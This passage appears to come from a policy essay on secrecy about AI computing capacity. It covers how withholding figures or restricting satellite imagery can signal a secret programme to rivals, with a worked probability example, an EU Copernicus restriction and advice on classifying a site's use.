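As an invented example, suppose the rival initially sees a 10% chance of a secret programme and expects such a programme to cause silence 80% of the time. If companies normally publish, with only a 5% chance of silence when there is no programme, silence raises the rival's estimate to 64%. If companies often withhold figures for commercial reasons, making the chance of silence without a programme 60%, the estimate rises only to about 13%. Officials who expect to need secrecy therefore have a reason to make it routine early. Residents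 and voters would then go without the figures in all the years when there was nothing to hide.

A rival can also misinterpret a lack of data. If American companies stopped reporting their capacity after a change in accounting rules, a Chinese analyst might think a military project had begun and recommend one in response. Because China's best machines were absent from the TOP500, foreigners had to rely on Jack Dongarra's guesses, which nobody could easily check.

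Restrictions on satellite images can reveal more than a general silence, because they mark a specific area. In May 2026 the United States asked the European Union to delay Copernicus images of part of the Gulf of Oman. The EU agreed seven weeks later to hold them for 24 hours. The Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) lists the coordinates of the area, a five-sided stretch of sea about 450 km wide, so anyone who read the official journal could see which area the allies wanted to hide. That area was too large for the coordinates to reveal the position of any ship, but a restriction around a single data center would reveal much more.

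Classifying how a site is used would give a rival less to notice than classifying its capacity. A secret training run on part of a commercial campus need not change any capacity figure that the company or a tracker publishes. If a government classified the run but left the capacity figures public, it would avoid creating the kind of gap that Flerov noticed in the journals.
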